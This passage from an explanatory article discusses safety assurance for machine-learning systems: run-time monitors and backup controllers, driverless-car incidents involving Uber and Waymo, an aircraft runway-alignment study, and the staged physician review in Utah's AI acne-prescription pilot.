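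False alarms limit the opposite policy of braking whenever something looks strange. A detector that wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary images raises six false alarms a minute at ten images per second. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce that number, but the car would react later. Uber introduced its one-second delay because of the same worry about false alarms.

Unfamiliarity is also a poor measure of danger. The network that missed a white car next to a pedestrian in white trousers was probably trained on many images of white cars. The car in San Antonio didn't need a novelty detector, because it had already identified the hazard. It lacked an adequate rule for what to do next.

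### A simpler system in reserve

Engineers can also pair a learned model with a simpler system that takes over when a monitor detects danger. Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance, and the US aviation regulator's report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses it as a way to reduce the risk from learned components. In a car, the monitor might check the distance to the nearest object of any kind and trigger the brakes if it becomes too short, so it wouldn't need to recognise a mattress. If both the monitor and the simpler system are ordinary software, testers can check them with the methods that work for the landing-gear alarm.

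If a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses and the monitor misses 1% of those errors, the two together fail once in 100,000 uses. But testers can measure that 1% only on known errors. If the monitor and the model share a camera, fog or dirt may cause both to fail, and the miss rate in unforeseen conditions could be far higher.

In Tempe, the backup for Uber's self-driving software was a human operator. The car also had Volvo's own collision-avoidance system, but the design switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving.

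Waymo's cars can refer difficult decisions to remote staff, but this safeguard has also failed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after the recall repair. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car's procedure was reasonable for an uncertain situation, but it had no protection against a wrong answer. One remedy would be a rule that a single remote answer is never enough to let a car pass a possible school bus.

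Stopping is the usual last resort for a driverless car, but it is also risky. The Next Web reports that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo cars blocking intersections, and that an outage in Wuhan in April 2026 stopped more than a hundred driverless cars in traffic. When that many cars stop for the same reason, they can hold up an ambulance, which is more serious than the nuisance of one car stopping at an unfamiliar obstacle.

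An aircraft often can't stop. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that uses neural networks and camera images to line up an aircraft with the centre of the runway after touchdown. It considers one version that a human can override and another with no human. Without a human, the reserve system must steer the aircraft at landing speed, so it needs much of the neural networks' ability.

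### Release in stages

Whatever the defences, some surprises will appear only in real use. Developers can limit the harm by starting with few users and close supervision. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI app from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the details:

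| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Failure rate that a clean record still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the first 100 | two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | about 3% |
| 2 | up to the 500th | a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | about 0.6% |
| 3 | all later patients | a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | depends on the number reviewed |

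The last column applies the 3/p rule in reverse, at 95% confidence. A harmful mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not occurring among the first 500 patients.

The pilot also combines staging with a narrow ODD. It covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and severe or complex cases go to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). For such low-risk drugs, 0.6% may be acceptable, but 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that can kill.

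To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The agreement target is an average, so the app could meet it even if all 25 disagreements allowed in 500 cases involved the same rare skin condition mistaken for acne. The state could fix this by reviewing disagreements by type before giving approval.

Later monitoring is more likely to catch a bad reaction than a misdiagnosis. A patient with a bad reaction will probably report it, and a physician will then review the case, but a patient whose rash was never acne may just not improve. If such a misdiagnosis happens once in 1,000 prescriptions, 10,000 patients will include about ten cases, and there is a 35% chance that the 10% sample contains none of them. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), written by a consumer-advocacy group before the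 acne pilot began, objects that in staged designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This describes the third stage fairly, though continuous review would eliminate most of the app's intended savings in time and money.

Utah's earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions reviews more patients but spreads them more thinly. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Finding no failures among all 1,250 would put the overall failure rate below about 0.24%. But the pilot covers 192 drugs, an average of between six and seven patients per drug, so the reviews could easily miss a fault that affects only one drug.

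A stage must also last long enough to include the conditions that matter. Waymo's faulty release of 20 August 2025 did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and the first school-bus event that Waymo traced to it happened on 22 September. Several weeks of limited use had apparently not revealed the fault. Similarly, an acne pilot that starts in October will have no summer patients for months, and sunburn could complicate their diagnosis and treatment.

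The current thresholds also don't account for retraining. If Nolla retrained its model after the 400th patient, only 100 more patients would get full review. The state could prevent this by sending every retrained model back to the first stage.
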